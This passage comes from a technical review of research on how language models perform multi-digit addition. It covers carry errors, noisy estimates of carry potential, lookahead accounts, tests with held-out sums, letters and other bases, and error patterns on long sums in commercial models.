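Most of these sums were hard or uncommon but still within the training distribution. Two-operand sums with hard carries, for example, make up an eighth of the training data. The clearest exception is the shared-prefix test with four operands. The four-operand model trained on a million sums, so it would have seen about one sum of this kind, yet it got 97% of the test sums right. This is good evidence against the model using rules tied to particular combinations of operands. It is weaker evidence about carrying, because each column of these sums can still resemble columns in the training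 data.

Rarity also doesn't explain which sums were hardest. Boundary sums are equally common however many operands there are, but accuracy on them still fell from 98% to 95%. With three operands, they were harder than shared-prefix sums, which are much rarer. Many boundary sums contain several close carries, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. These models write the units first and don't need lookahead, so a short lookahead can't explain the mistakes. Imprecise column sums would be a more natural explanation. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report only that each model scored above 97% on ordinary sums. By default they also sampled answers with some randomness, which can cause errors too.

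During training, the models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even though they wrote the units first. Partway through, their wrong answers clustered around the correct total in a roughly bell-shaped curve that narrowed over time. A procedure that carries from right to left could not get the higher digits right while the lower ones were still wrong, so at that stage the models seem to have been estimating the size of the total.

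### Carrying as a noisy estimate

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that language models also estimate carries in this way. In their noisy quantization model, a network estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to a whole number instead of passing a carry from column to column.

The carry potential of a column is a weighted sum of the raw column sums to its right. The nearest one counts for a tenth, the next for a hundredth, and so on:

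$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the raw sum one column to the right, $r_2$ the raw sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the raw sums to the right are 9 and 12, so

$$\Phi = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02,$$

and the carry is 1. The same figure comes from adding the ends of the two operands, 47 + 55 = 102, and dividing by 100. The carry potential is therefore just the size of everything to the right of the column.

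The model then assumes that the network's estimate contains random noise $\varepsilon$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted carry is

$$\hat c = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor.$$

A mistake occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. For 147 + 255, the carry potential is 1.02. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, the estimate falls below 1 about 34% of the time, and the answer then begins with a 3. For 147 + 293, the carry potential is 1.40, and noise of this size would almost never change the carry. Mistakes should therefore be common when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and very rare halfway between.

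Wen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers on Qwen3-4B, a model that uses single-digit tokens. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. The rate of off-by-one errors peaked near 1 and 2 and was lowest near 1.5, as predicted. The best fit had $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five. The first and last digits of the answer didn't follow the pattern as well.

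Sums of three ten-digit numbers are probably rare in ordinary text, but the training data are unknown. The sums that caused mistakes weren't rare among the test sums, since roughly a tenth of columns in random sums have a carry potential within 0.05 of a whole number. The test is therefore mainly a test of difficulty, whether or not sums of three ten-digit numbers were rare in training.

The noise stands for differences between sums that the carry potential doesn't capture. It isn't randomness in the output, because Qwen3-4B always wrote its most probable next digit and so would give the same answer to the same sum every time. The differences could come from imprecision in the network or from particular digits that the model handles badly.

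### Can the carry be recovered?

If errors arise when the network turns an estimate into a digit, it might still contain the information needed for the correct digit. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the raw column sum and another to read the carry potential, then used both to check each digit the model was about to write. If that digit could not result from the raw sum and a carry compatible with the estimate, give or take 0.1, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied.

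This method raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged. But a simpler method, in which a single probe read the correct digit directly, reached 89.13%. The experiment shows that the network contains useful information that it doesn't use in its answers, but it gives little reason to prefer the carry potential as a description of that information.

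A follow-up better shows where the errors come from. In a version of the method with no margin for error, the two probes gave 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. Errors in the estimated carries therefore reduced accuracy more than errors in the estimated column sums.

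Wen and colleagues also pushed the network's activations towards a higher or lower carry. A small push changed the digit when the carry potential was near a whole number, while other cases needed a larger one. This supports the idea of a graded estimate, although the published example covers only a few representative cases.

### Short lookahead or noisy estimate?

One-column lookahead and noisy estimation both predict errors when the next column to the right has a raw sum of 9, so the same wrong answers can seem to support either account. The lookahead ignores the columns beyond that one and treats all raw sums of 9 alike, whereas the noisy estimate depends on how close all the columns to the right, taken together, come to producing a carry.

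A one-column lookahead and a noisy estimate of the carry potential tend to fail on different sums. In 150 + 240 = 390, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 0, so a one-column lookahead has to guess the hundreds digit. The carry potential is 0.90, and with $\sigma$ at 0.05, a noisy estimate would go wrong only about 2% of the time. In 149 + 249 = 398, the tens digits add up to 8, so a one-column lookahead correctly rules out a carry. But the units digits add up to 18, which brings the carry potential to 0.98, and the noisy estimate would go wrong about a third of the time.

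Baeumel and colleagues' results fit a noisy estimate better than a blind guess. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model with as much noise as Wen and colleagues found should get the hundreds digit right in about 69% of sums with a carry and 76% of those without one, averaged over all possible units digits. Mistral scored 77% and 71%, while guessing would give 50% for both. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and from sums with three operands. A model that looks two columns ahead but sometimes misreads the second could produce similar figures. Sorting the existing test sums by their units digits would be an easy way to learn more.

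The lookahead account has an advantage with more operands because its rule implies that accuracy will fall, although the predicted figures depend on how the network guesses. In the noisy quantization model, a fixed amount of noise would produce roughly the same error rate for any number of operands, so Wen and colleagues could match the decline only by fitting a higher noise level each time operands were added. They suggest that more operands dilute the network's attention, but this is a post hoc explanation for the added noise.

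Longer carry chains are less useful for distinguishing a limited lookahead from a noisy estimate. Once a chain is longer than the lookahead, additional columns don't make the guess any worse. They also make little difference to a noisy estimate, because carry potentials of 0.99 and 0.999999 are both so close to 1 that the estimate is nearly a coin flip. Both accounts differ from a procedure that passes the carry along column by column and sometimes loses it, which would get worse with every column the carry has to cross. They also differ from a model that makes independent errors on close carries.

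A noisy estimate and a short lookahead are both shortcuts that can give wrong answers, but each is a unified procedure rather than a heuristic ensemble because it applies the same rule to every column. They differ considerably from the school method because they work out each carry from scratch.

The noise may be the exception. If it depends on particular digit pairs or operand sizes, the smooth error curve might be an average over many narrow rules. Comparing problems with the same raw column sums but different digits, such as 246 + 155 and 264 + 137, would show whether the noise depends on these factors.

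### Wrong digits with the right parity

If noisy carries were a general feature of arithmetic in language models, they should also appear in multiplication, since long multiplication ends with addition. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on five small models with 16,991 products, ranging from products of one-digit numbers to products of three-digit and four-digit numbers, and including every product of two two-digit numbers. Such problems are hard for small models but barely out of distribution.

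The noisy quantization model failed for Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit products, where its best fit had an $R^2$ of −1.74. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means a fit no better than a flat line at the average error rate, so the fitted curve did worse than assuming that the carry potential made no difference. One reason may be that carries are much larger in multiplication. The carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 3 when adding three numbers.

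Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of these wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Random wrong digits would match in 4 out of 9 cases, or 44.4%. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be off-by-one mistakes. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of errors were off by one, although only the largest products reach those columns.

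The parity of a product's tens digit depends only on the units digits of both operands and whether each tens digit is odd or even. In 23 × 47 = 1081, both tens digits are even, so they can be replaced with zeros. This leaves 3 × 7 = 21, which has an even tens digit, as does 1081. Finding the parity this way requires 400 cases, compared with 10,000 for the exact tens digit, so a small model might learn parity more reliably than the digit itself. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average, so they often had roughly the right size as well as the right parity. This looks more like several partial procedures working in parallel than one long multiplication with occasional errors, but Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the network's internals to check.

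The finding may not extend far beyond this model:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma show no effect. Llama uses tokens of up to three digits, but separating the digits with spaces made no difference, and Gemma already uses single-digit tokens. Bolton and colleagues suggest that both models may be too inaccurate on large products to do much more than guess. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. The effect also doesn't grow with accuracy within the Qwen family, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right but preserved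 parity much less often.

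## Unfamiliar number ranges, symbols and bases

Unlike carry tests, which make a sum harder, the tests in this section change operand order, number range or notation, none of which should matter to a procedure that adds column by column. If a letter replaced each digit, for example, the steps would stay the same once the model knew which letter stood for which digit. Rules tied to familiar numbers should fail under at least some of these changes.

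### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found an early sign of such rules in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They tested GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a public text collection in which they could count how often each number occurred. The models did better on arithmetic with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth.

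The models are now old, and the result is only a correlation. Common numbers tend to be small or round, so their sums may be easier because they have few carries, as in 50 + 30. A model may also read rare numbers less reliably, even if it adds them in the usual way. Removing chosen sums from the training data is a more direct test.

### A block of sums missing from training

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They left out all 441 sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, although each of these numbers still appeared in other sums. The model got the held-out sums near the edge of this range right but failed on those in the middle. When they held out random sums instead, the model got all of them right.

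Column addition doesn't depend on distance from the edge of a gap, so this pattern fits rules about number ranges better. But the gap also removed every sum with 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 or 5 + 5 in the tens column. A model could still learn these pairs from the units column, but that column never receives a carry, so training had no examples of 4 + 4 + 1 or the other three pairs with a carry. Even a program that shared its column cases between columns would therefore fail on 180 of the 441 sums.

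These missing cases mattered when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out each column before the answer. The model had never seen 4 + 4 in the tens column. It still got 42 + 43 right, but it failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1. When the gap in the training data was only ten numbers wide, the model got every sum right without writing out the columns. Hu and colleagues attribute this to nearby sums in the training data, but that data also included every column case.

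Three-digit operands avoid this problem because every column case still occurs in the tens column. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on sums in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. They again left out a block of sums, and the model usually failed on the omitted sums when both hundreds digits were 4. It answered 501 to 400 + 401 and 502 to 400 + 402, instead of 801 and 802.

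The last two digits of these answers are right, and 4 + 4 occurred often in the other columns, so the model seems to have added column by column but learned the hundreds column separately. This isn't true of every model. Lee and colleagues' models often answered correctly when the hundreds column contained a digit that had never appeared there in training.

GPT-3.5 had much less trouble. After fine-tuning on base-9 sums with a gap 300 numbers wide, it got 97.5% of the sums in the gap right, compared with 99.98% when random sums were held out. Hu and colleagues still see a small drop in accuracy in the gap and suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant examples. But if a training sum can be "similar" from 100 or more away, it is hard to say what result would count against their explanation. The model may equally well have learned a general procedure that is less accurate in the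 gap, which fits the result at least as well.

Retraining a network on incomplete data may also change the method it learns, which limits what any such gap can show. Hu and colleagues found gaps in modular addition too, in a setting where earlier researchers had concluded that small networks learn a systematic method. If the incomplete data led the networks to a different method, the gaps provide little evidence about networks trained on complete data.

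### The same sum in the opposite order

Researchers can test any model by changing the operand order, since this requires no retraining. Yan, Lu and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, 2025) built a set of 100,000 sums with operands of up to 20 digits and included each sum in both orders. Their standard prompt asked the models to think step by step, so the results reflect written working as well as internal computation.

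Yan and colleagues counted a violation when a model added two numbers correctly in one order but not the other. With the least random output setting, Qwen2.5-7B had 7,442 violations in 50,000 pairs and Llama-3.1-8B had 13,324. They take such counts as evidence that the models don't understand addition.

But any model that makes mistakes will produce violations. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of sums right. If its mistakes on the two orders were unrelated, it would get the first order right and the second wrong in $0.83 \times 0.17$, or about 14%, of pairs. That is roughly 7,100 violations, and the same calculation gives about 12,300 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both figures are close to the reported ones, so random errors could account for most of the violations.

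In a stricter count, Yan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each sum and included only the pairs in which the difference between the two orders persisted in all ten. Llama-3.1-8B had only 6 such pairs, but the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had 1,771, or 3.5%. Random slips are very unlikely to explain such persistent differences.

A column procedure could also produce a persistent order effect, without narrow rules. In one of the paper's examples, a model added 1,364 and 2,638 correctly in one order, giving 4,002, but answered 3,902 in the other, losing the carry out of the tens. A column procedure could do this if its imprecision depended on the exact input, as it seems to in Wen and colleagues' account of carrying. Lost carries in most of the 1,771 cases would favour a column procedure, while errors unrelated to carries would favour a heuristic ensemble.

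### Accuracy by length

Yan and colleagues also argue that a model following a rule should never do better on longer sums. They report that many models get worse at four to six digits and then improve at eight to ten. They attribute this pattern to separate heuristics for different lengths.

Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't show this recovery. Accuracy falls from 95% at four digits to 79% at nine, stays there until 13 digits, and drops to 51.5% at 19 before rising to 57.7% at 20. The plateau is odd for a procedure that makes independent errors in each column, but it could reflect uneven training across lengths. The rise at the end may come from the test. No operand exceeds $2^{64} - 1$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so every 20-digit operand begins with a 1, which makes the first column easier.

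### Letters in place of digits

Yan and colleagues' most striking result comes from replacing the digits 0 to 9 with letters. In one version, 1,364 becomes "dieh".

| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
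| Llama-3.3-70B, retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.2% | 27.2% |

Yan and colleagues write in their summary that accuracy fell to 7.5% or less, which is true of some models but not of Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that models match familiar patterns instead of applying an abstract rule.

However, the prompt gave the models a complete addition table for the letters, instructions for column addition and two worked examples, so they did not have to work out what the letters meant. In one published failure, the model correctly looked up e + i (6 + 3) as c (9), but in the next column it gave i + e as r (8). The table lists this pair only as e + i. This is an error in using the table, and it is weak evidence of how the model adds 6 and 3 in ordinary digits.

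The scores by length suggest that a model can follow the supplied procedure, though badly. The last column of the table below shows the scores expected if a model gets each digit column right 74% of the time, independently of the others. The 74% is chosen to fit the data.

| Digits per operand | Qwen2.5-7B with letters | Expected at 74% per column |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 22.9% |
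| 7–9 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A single procedure that makes frequent errors would explain this close fit. But in another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 29% on letter sums with up to three digits and 0.07% on those with four to six. That drop is far too steep for the same explanation, so the fit may not hold in general.

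Sums were harder still when ordinary digits were given new values. When Yan and colleagues used a key that swapped digits with one another, such as 0 and 1, Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% of the shortest sums right and none of the longer ones. The digits' usual meanings probably interfered, as they would for a person.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Telling models the rule for addition did not reliably help in tests by Yan and colleagues, who used ordinary digits and prompts that explained column addition and gave worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B's score for correct carrying fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt. Some Llama models did about as well as before or slightly better with certain prompts. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to explain addition itself before solving the sum had little effect.

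These carrying scores may be unreliable because a second language model judged the written steps. That model marked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's column additions as correct only 82% of the time, although Claude got 99.8% of the answers right.

Hu and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5. It was less accurate at ordinary addition when given detailed rules than when asked directly for the answer, but the rules helped in base 9, where it had little skill to begin with. Detailed instructions seem to disrupt a method that already works. They could also disrupt an internal column procedure that differs from the written one, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model has no rule.

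This also complicates the letter test, which both replaced the digits and added instructions, so some of the drop may come from the instructions. A fairer comparison would give the models the same table and instructions with ordinary digits.

### Other bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, for example, 75 + 48 is 134. They also checked that the models understood the base by asking which number comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) reports that Wu and colleagues found performance dropped consistently and substantially across their unfamiliar tasks, even though the models understood the instructions.

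Scores on arithmetic in an unfamiliar base can be misleading because some sums have the same answer in that base as in base 10. Hu and colleagues point out that 236 + 321 is 557 in both base 9 and base 10. A model that ignored the base would get about a quarter of random two-digit base-9 sums right. GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of three-digit base-9 sums right, whether or not sums with the same answer in both bases were counted.

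A model's failure to add in another base is also weak evidence about how it adds in decimal, because a method that works for all decimal addition could be useless in base 9. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a network trained on base-10 sums represented remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while one trained on base-15 sums represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

Correct answers can be equally misleading now that many models write out long reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7. In some, a model adds 6 and 5 in decimal to get 11, divides by 7, writes 4 and carries 1. It also converts both numbers to decimal, adds 48 and 35, and converts 83 back to 146. The answer is right, but both methods rely on decimal addition, so they don't show that the model's usual way of adding works in other bases.

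Repeated attempts can help distinguish slips from systematic faults, since a model that merely slips should eventually get the sum right. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem in base 7 and base 10, with up to ten digits. Similar accuracy on the first attempt could accompany very different shares of problems solved at least once.

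### Reading the symbols or adding them?

The main objection to tests with new symbols is that they also measure reading and rule-following. A model must recognize the symbols, follow the key and write its answer in the same notation, and it could fail at any of these steps even if its adding mechanism works. Yan and colleagues' own results support this objection. Retraining Llama-3.3-70B on long written reasoning raised its score with letters from 4.0% to 27.2%, while its score with digits fell slightly. If both tests measured how well the model adds, the scores should have moved together.

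One reply is to test reading separately from arithmetic. In *1,729 vs. १७२९* (2026), Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts. Four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated between 77% and 92% of the test numbers into ordinary digits, but their accuracy on arithmetic fell by 66–87% on average. All four translated the Telugu numbers perfectly, yet Telugu numerals cut the odds of a correct answer to about a sixteenth in a statistical analysis that left out Gemini.

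Poor reading alone can't explain this drop. But the models had to answer immediately and in the same script, without first writing the numbers in ordinary digits, and combining these steps may be harder than doing each one separately. Supplying a digit key helped more than any other change to the prompt, but reversed only a small part of the drop. A better control would let the model translate the numbers, add them and translate the answer back, and would score each step separately. Another would use a meaningless look-up table of the same size to measure how well the model follows a table without arithmetic.

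A more direct way to rule out trouble reading new symbols is to train the model until it is fluent in them. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 sums, leaving out one block of them. With ordinary digits, the model showed no obvious drop in accuracy on the withheld sums. They then replaced the digits with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The model got nearly 100% of the training sums right, so it could clearly read the letters, but its accuracy dropped on the withheld sums.

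This is good evidence that the model's method for adding digits did not transfer to letters, but it doesn't show what that method was. A general column procedure could depend on digit tokens just as easily as a set of narrow rules could, and either would then fail on letters.

Hu and colleagues used letters partly because the model might have seen base-9 sums during pretraining. Researchers can invent a key after the model is trained, but they have no similar way to establish that a number range or a base was rare in a commercial model's training data.

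Researchers usually estimate how common examples were in a model's training data by counting them in public text. In four open collections, Reddy and colleagues found that Devanagari numerals made up 9.1% of digits and Kannada numerals only 0.2%, yet the two scripts reduced the odds of a correct answer by almost the same factor. Frequency may matter less than expected, or the models may have trained on text with different proportions of these numerals.

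## Long sums given to commercial models

Researchers who test commercial models can't control the training data and usually see only the answers. But they can collect thousands of wrong answers to sums in ordinary digits, which avoids the problems that new symbols and detailed instructions cause. In most of these tests, they lengthen the operands and examine how accuracy falls and what the mistakes have in common.

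### Ten thousand sums for each model

Bie and colleagues at Google drew 100 random pairs of operands for every length from 1 to 100 digits. They sent each sum to seven systems with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Several other prompts gave no significant improvement.

Bie and colleagues scored the responses leniently. They removed any commas and took the string of digits closest to the correct sum as the model's answer, so a response that gave the right sum and then replaced it with a wrong one still counted as correct.

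A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It made few mistakes, mostly when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the output. The accuracy of the other six systems fell well below 100% as the operands grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones, however.

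Bie and colleagues then counted two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the answer's first six digits match a sum with one operand shifted. For 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, shifting the first operand one place to the left gives 5,679,006, so any answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one and is next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10.

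| Model | Digits per token | Errors of either kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the operands. Of the 17,971 answers that met the rule for either error, only 543 met both rules. Some of the remaining errors were "runaway" answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. Because models make most of their mistakes on long sums, these results mainly describe long sums.

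### Why the close-carry errors are informative

Only about 2% of random errors would meet the rule for close-carry errors, because about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, and a random wrong digit has a one-in-nine chance of being off by one in the required direction.

The rule also separates close-carry errors from random carrying errors. If a right-to-left procedure dropped carries at random, whatever the column sum, only about a quarter of its errors would meet the rule.

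Bie and colleagues instead found that the two close-carry combinations were much more common than any other pairing of wrong digit and neighbouring column sum. This is good evidence against random forgetting. It fits the noisy quantization model, since a close carry is a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

Close-carry errors also tend to leave most of the answer correct. A model that gets nearly every digit of a 75-digit answer right must be processing the columns in some way, because a rough estimate of the total would not give it the middle digits, but it could still use different rules in different columns.

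The category doesn't distinguish a noisy column sum from a short lookahead. A column sum of 10 can be a raw sum of 10 with no incoming carry, or a raw sum of 9 with one. A one-column lookahead gets the first case right and the second right only by chance, while a noisy column sum would cause mistakes in both. Bie and colleagues pool the two cases, but anyone with their data could separate them.

### Misalignment and three-digit tokens

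GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the operands was a multiple of three, particularly on longer sums. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 76-digit number becomes 25 three-digit tokens followed by a single-digit token. GPT-5 therefore seems to make more mistakes when a number ends in a token of one or two digits.

The rate of misalignment errors followed the same cycle of three in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also use three-digit tokens, but not in the three models with single-digit tokens. This difference is hard to explain by anything except tokenization.

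In Singh and Strouse's example, the answer's tokens cover different columns from the operands' tokens. This mismatch can't explain the cycle by itself, because it occurs whenever the answer has one more digit than the operands, which is true of about 60% of long sums whatever their length. A more likely cause is that a short final token changes the place value of every token before it. Three-digit tokens aren't necessarily worse overall, though, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors.

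The size of the shift also tends to match the number of digits in a token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted an operand by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. In every model except GPT-5, the first operand nearly always ended up too far left relative to the second. Bie and colleagues suggest this reflects the habit of writing the longer number first.

A model could also produce the same answers by dropping digits when it copies an operand and then adding correctly. If it drops the last digit of 123,456, it adds 555,555 + 12,345 and gets 567,900, which fits the rule for a one-place shift. Dropping a digit late in a long second operand has a similar effect on the start of the answer, and dropping a three-digit token looks like a shift of three places. Some "misalignment" errors may therefore be copying errors.

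### Independent mistakes on close carries

Bie and colleagues also tested whether a model's mistakes on different close carries are independent, as their formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes. Here $p$ is the chance of a mistake on each close carry and $n$ is the number of close carries in the sum.

They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They kept only those that the model had answered correctly or with a close-carry error, and chose $p$ to match the overall error rate. Suppose that a model gets 60% of these sums right. Then

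$$p = 1 - 0.6^{1/15} \approx 3.3\%.$$

Counting from the left, the first mistake should fall on the first close carry in 3.3% of the sums, on the second in slightly fewer, and on the fifteenth in 2.1%. Bie and colleagues compared these predicted rates with where the first mistakes actually occurred. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B and looser for some other models.

Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted on the last close carry. Bie and colleagues link this to generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. Another possible reason is that no column to the right of the last close carry sums to 9 or 10, so its incoming carry is easy to determine. Earlier close carries are sometimes next to another one, which makes them harder. If so, the mistakes depend partly on neighbouring columns and aren't fully independent.

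The test doesn't show whether the model worked from the left or the right end of the answer, because independent mistakes produce the same kind of curve in either direction. It also doesn't show that all close carries are equally difficult, because the curve has the same shape if hard and easy ones are scattered at random.

More importantly, the test covers only one value of $n$, and Bie and colleagues fitted $p$ to the same sums. They therefore tested how mistakes are spread along an answer, but not whether $p$ stays the same as sums get longer.

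### Noise that crosses a threshold

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) examined how accuracy changes with length. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with written reasoning enabled. The eight tasks included decimal addition, binary addition, multiplication and reversing a list.

In their account, mistakes begin in attention. Each step of an addition requires only two digits and a carry, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits. These errors add up as the input gets longer. While the total error is small, the correct digit still has the highest score, and writing it down removes the error. Once the total error crosses a threshold, a wrong digit has the highest score, and the model writes that instead.

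The formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ measures the noise, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The symbols $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ stand for the gamma function and its incomplete version. When $q$ is a whole number, the formula gives the chance that the squares of $q$ random draws from a standard normal distribution add up to less than $q/(rc^2)$. As $c$ grows, this limit shrinks and mistakes become more likely.

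With $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The table uses this version with $r = 0.004$, close to the values fitted for DeepSeek R1 on addition. The last column shows the accuracy if every digit had the same independent chance of being wrong, with that chance set to give the same accuracy at ten digits.

| Digits per operand | Noise threshold | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
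| 5 | Over 99.9% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 46.5% | 84.3% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 71.0% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short sums and then drops quickly as the sums get longer. Raju and Netrapalli report that this formula fits most of their data well, while one that assumes independent errors for each output token does not.

A good fit to the accuracy curve is only indirect evidence for the cause, since Raju and Netrapalli didn't measure attention inside the models. They also had to choose how fast the noise grows with length. A version in which errors partly cancel fits about equally well, but they preferred the one above because its values of $q$ are easier to interpret.

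All three models did worse on binary addition than on decimal addition of the same length, although binary has far fewer digit pairs to learn. This may be because a binary column passes on an incoming carry whenever its digits are 0 and 1, which happens half the time, while a decimal column does so one time in ten. Models may also track position less reliably in a long string of zeros and ones.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the set procedure

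The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. The formula assumes a single procedure, so Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths.

Raju and Netrapalli therefore gave the models a set procedure and avoided the word "addition". The models had to split each number into a list of digits, reverse both lists, pair the digits, add each pair, carry from one entry to the next, and reverse the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then followed the formula, which they take as support for their suspicion.

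The procedure also helped the other two models. Judging by the fitted values, the length at which accuracy falls to about 60–65% rose from roughly 16 digits to 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek R1. In Yan and colleagues' tests, detailed rules made Qwen2.5-7B worse at carrying, so the benefit may depend on how well a model handles long written calculations.

Switching between algorithms is a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed more than the algorithm. Pairing the digits also makes them much harder to misalign, and misalignment was Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common error in Bie and colleagues' tests. A model that always used the same algorithm could still have an erratic accuracy curve if it sometimes misaligned the digits, and pairing them might fix that.

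In another experiment, Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with a power of $x$ that marked its place value. With these labels, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. The labels resemble the index hints that helped small transformers add longer numbers, which suggests that commercial models also have trouble keeping track of digits.

Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro switches algorithms, the switch may happen in its written reasoning. For example, it might add short numbers directly and split long ones into blocks. That would not show that the network contains more than one mechanism for addition.

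### Are the errors independent?

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, also found that accuracy falls too steeply to be explained by a constant error rate. They tested five commercial models on addition and two other repetitive tasks, with tools disabled. A formula assuming independent errors at a constant rate fitted none of the 19 combinations of model and task. Four other formulas fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the drop remains uncertain.

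These results don't necessarily contradict Bie and colleagues' finding that close-carry errors are largely independent. Bie and colleagues looked at where mistakes occur in sums with the same number of close carries, while the other two studies measured how accuracy changes with length.

Both findings can be true if $p$ rises with length. Suppose $p$ is 1% for 20-digit sums and 3% for 75-digit sums. Accuracy on the longer sums would then be about 63%, compared with 86% if $p$ stayed at 1%. Accuracy would fall faster than a constant rate would produce, even though the mistakes within each sum are independent.

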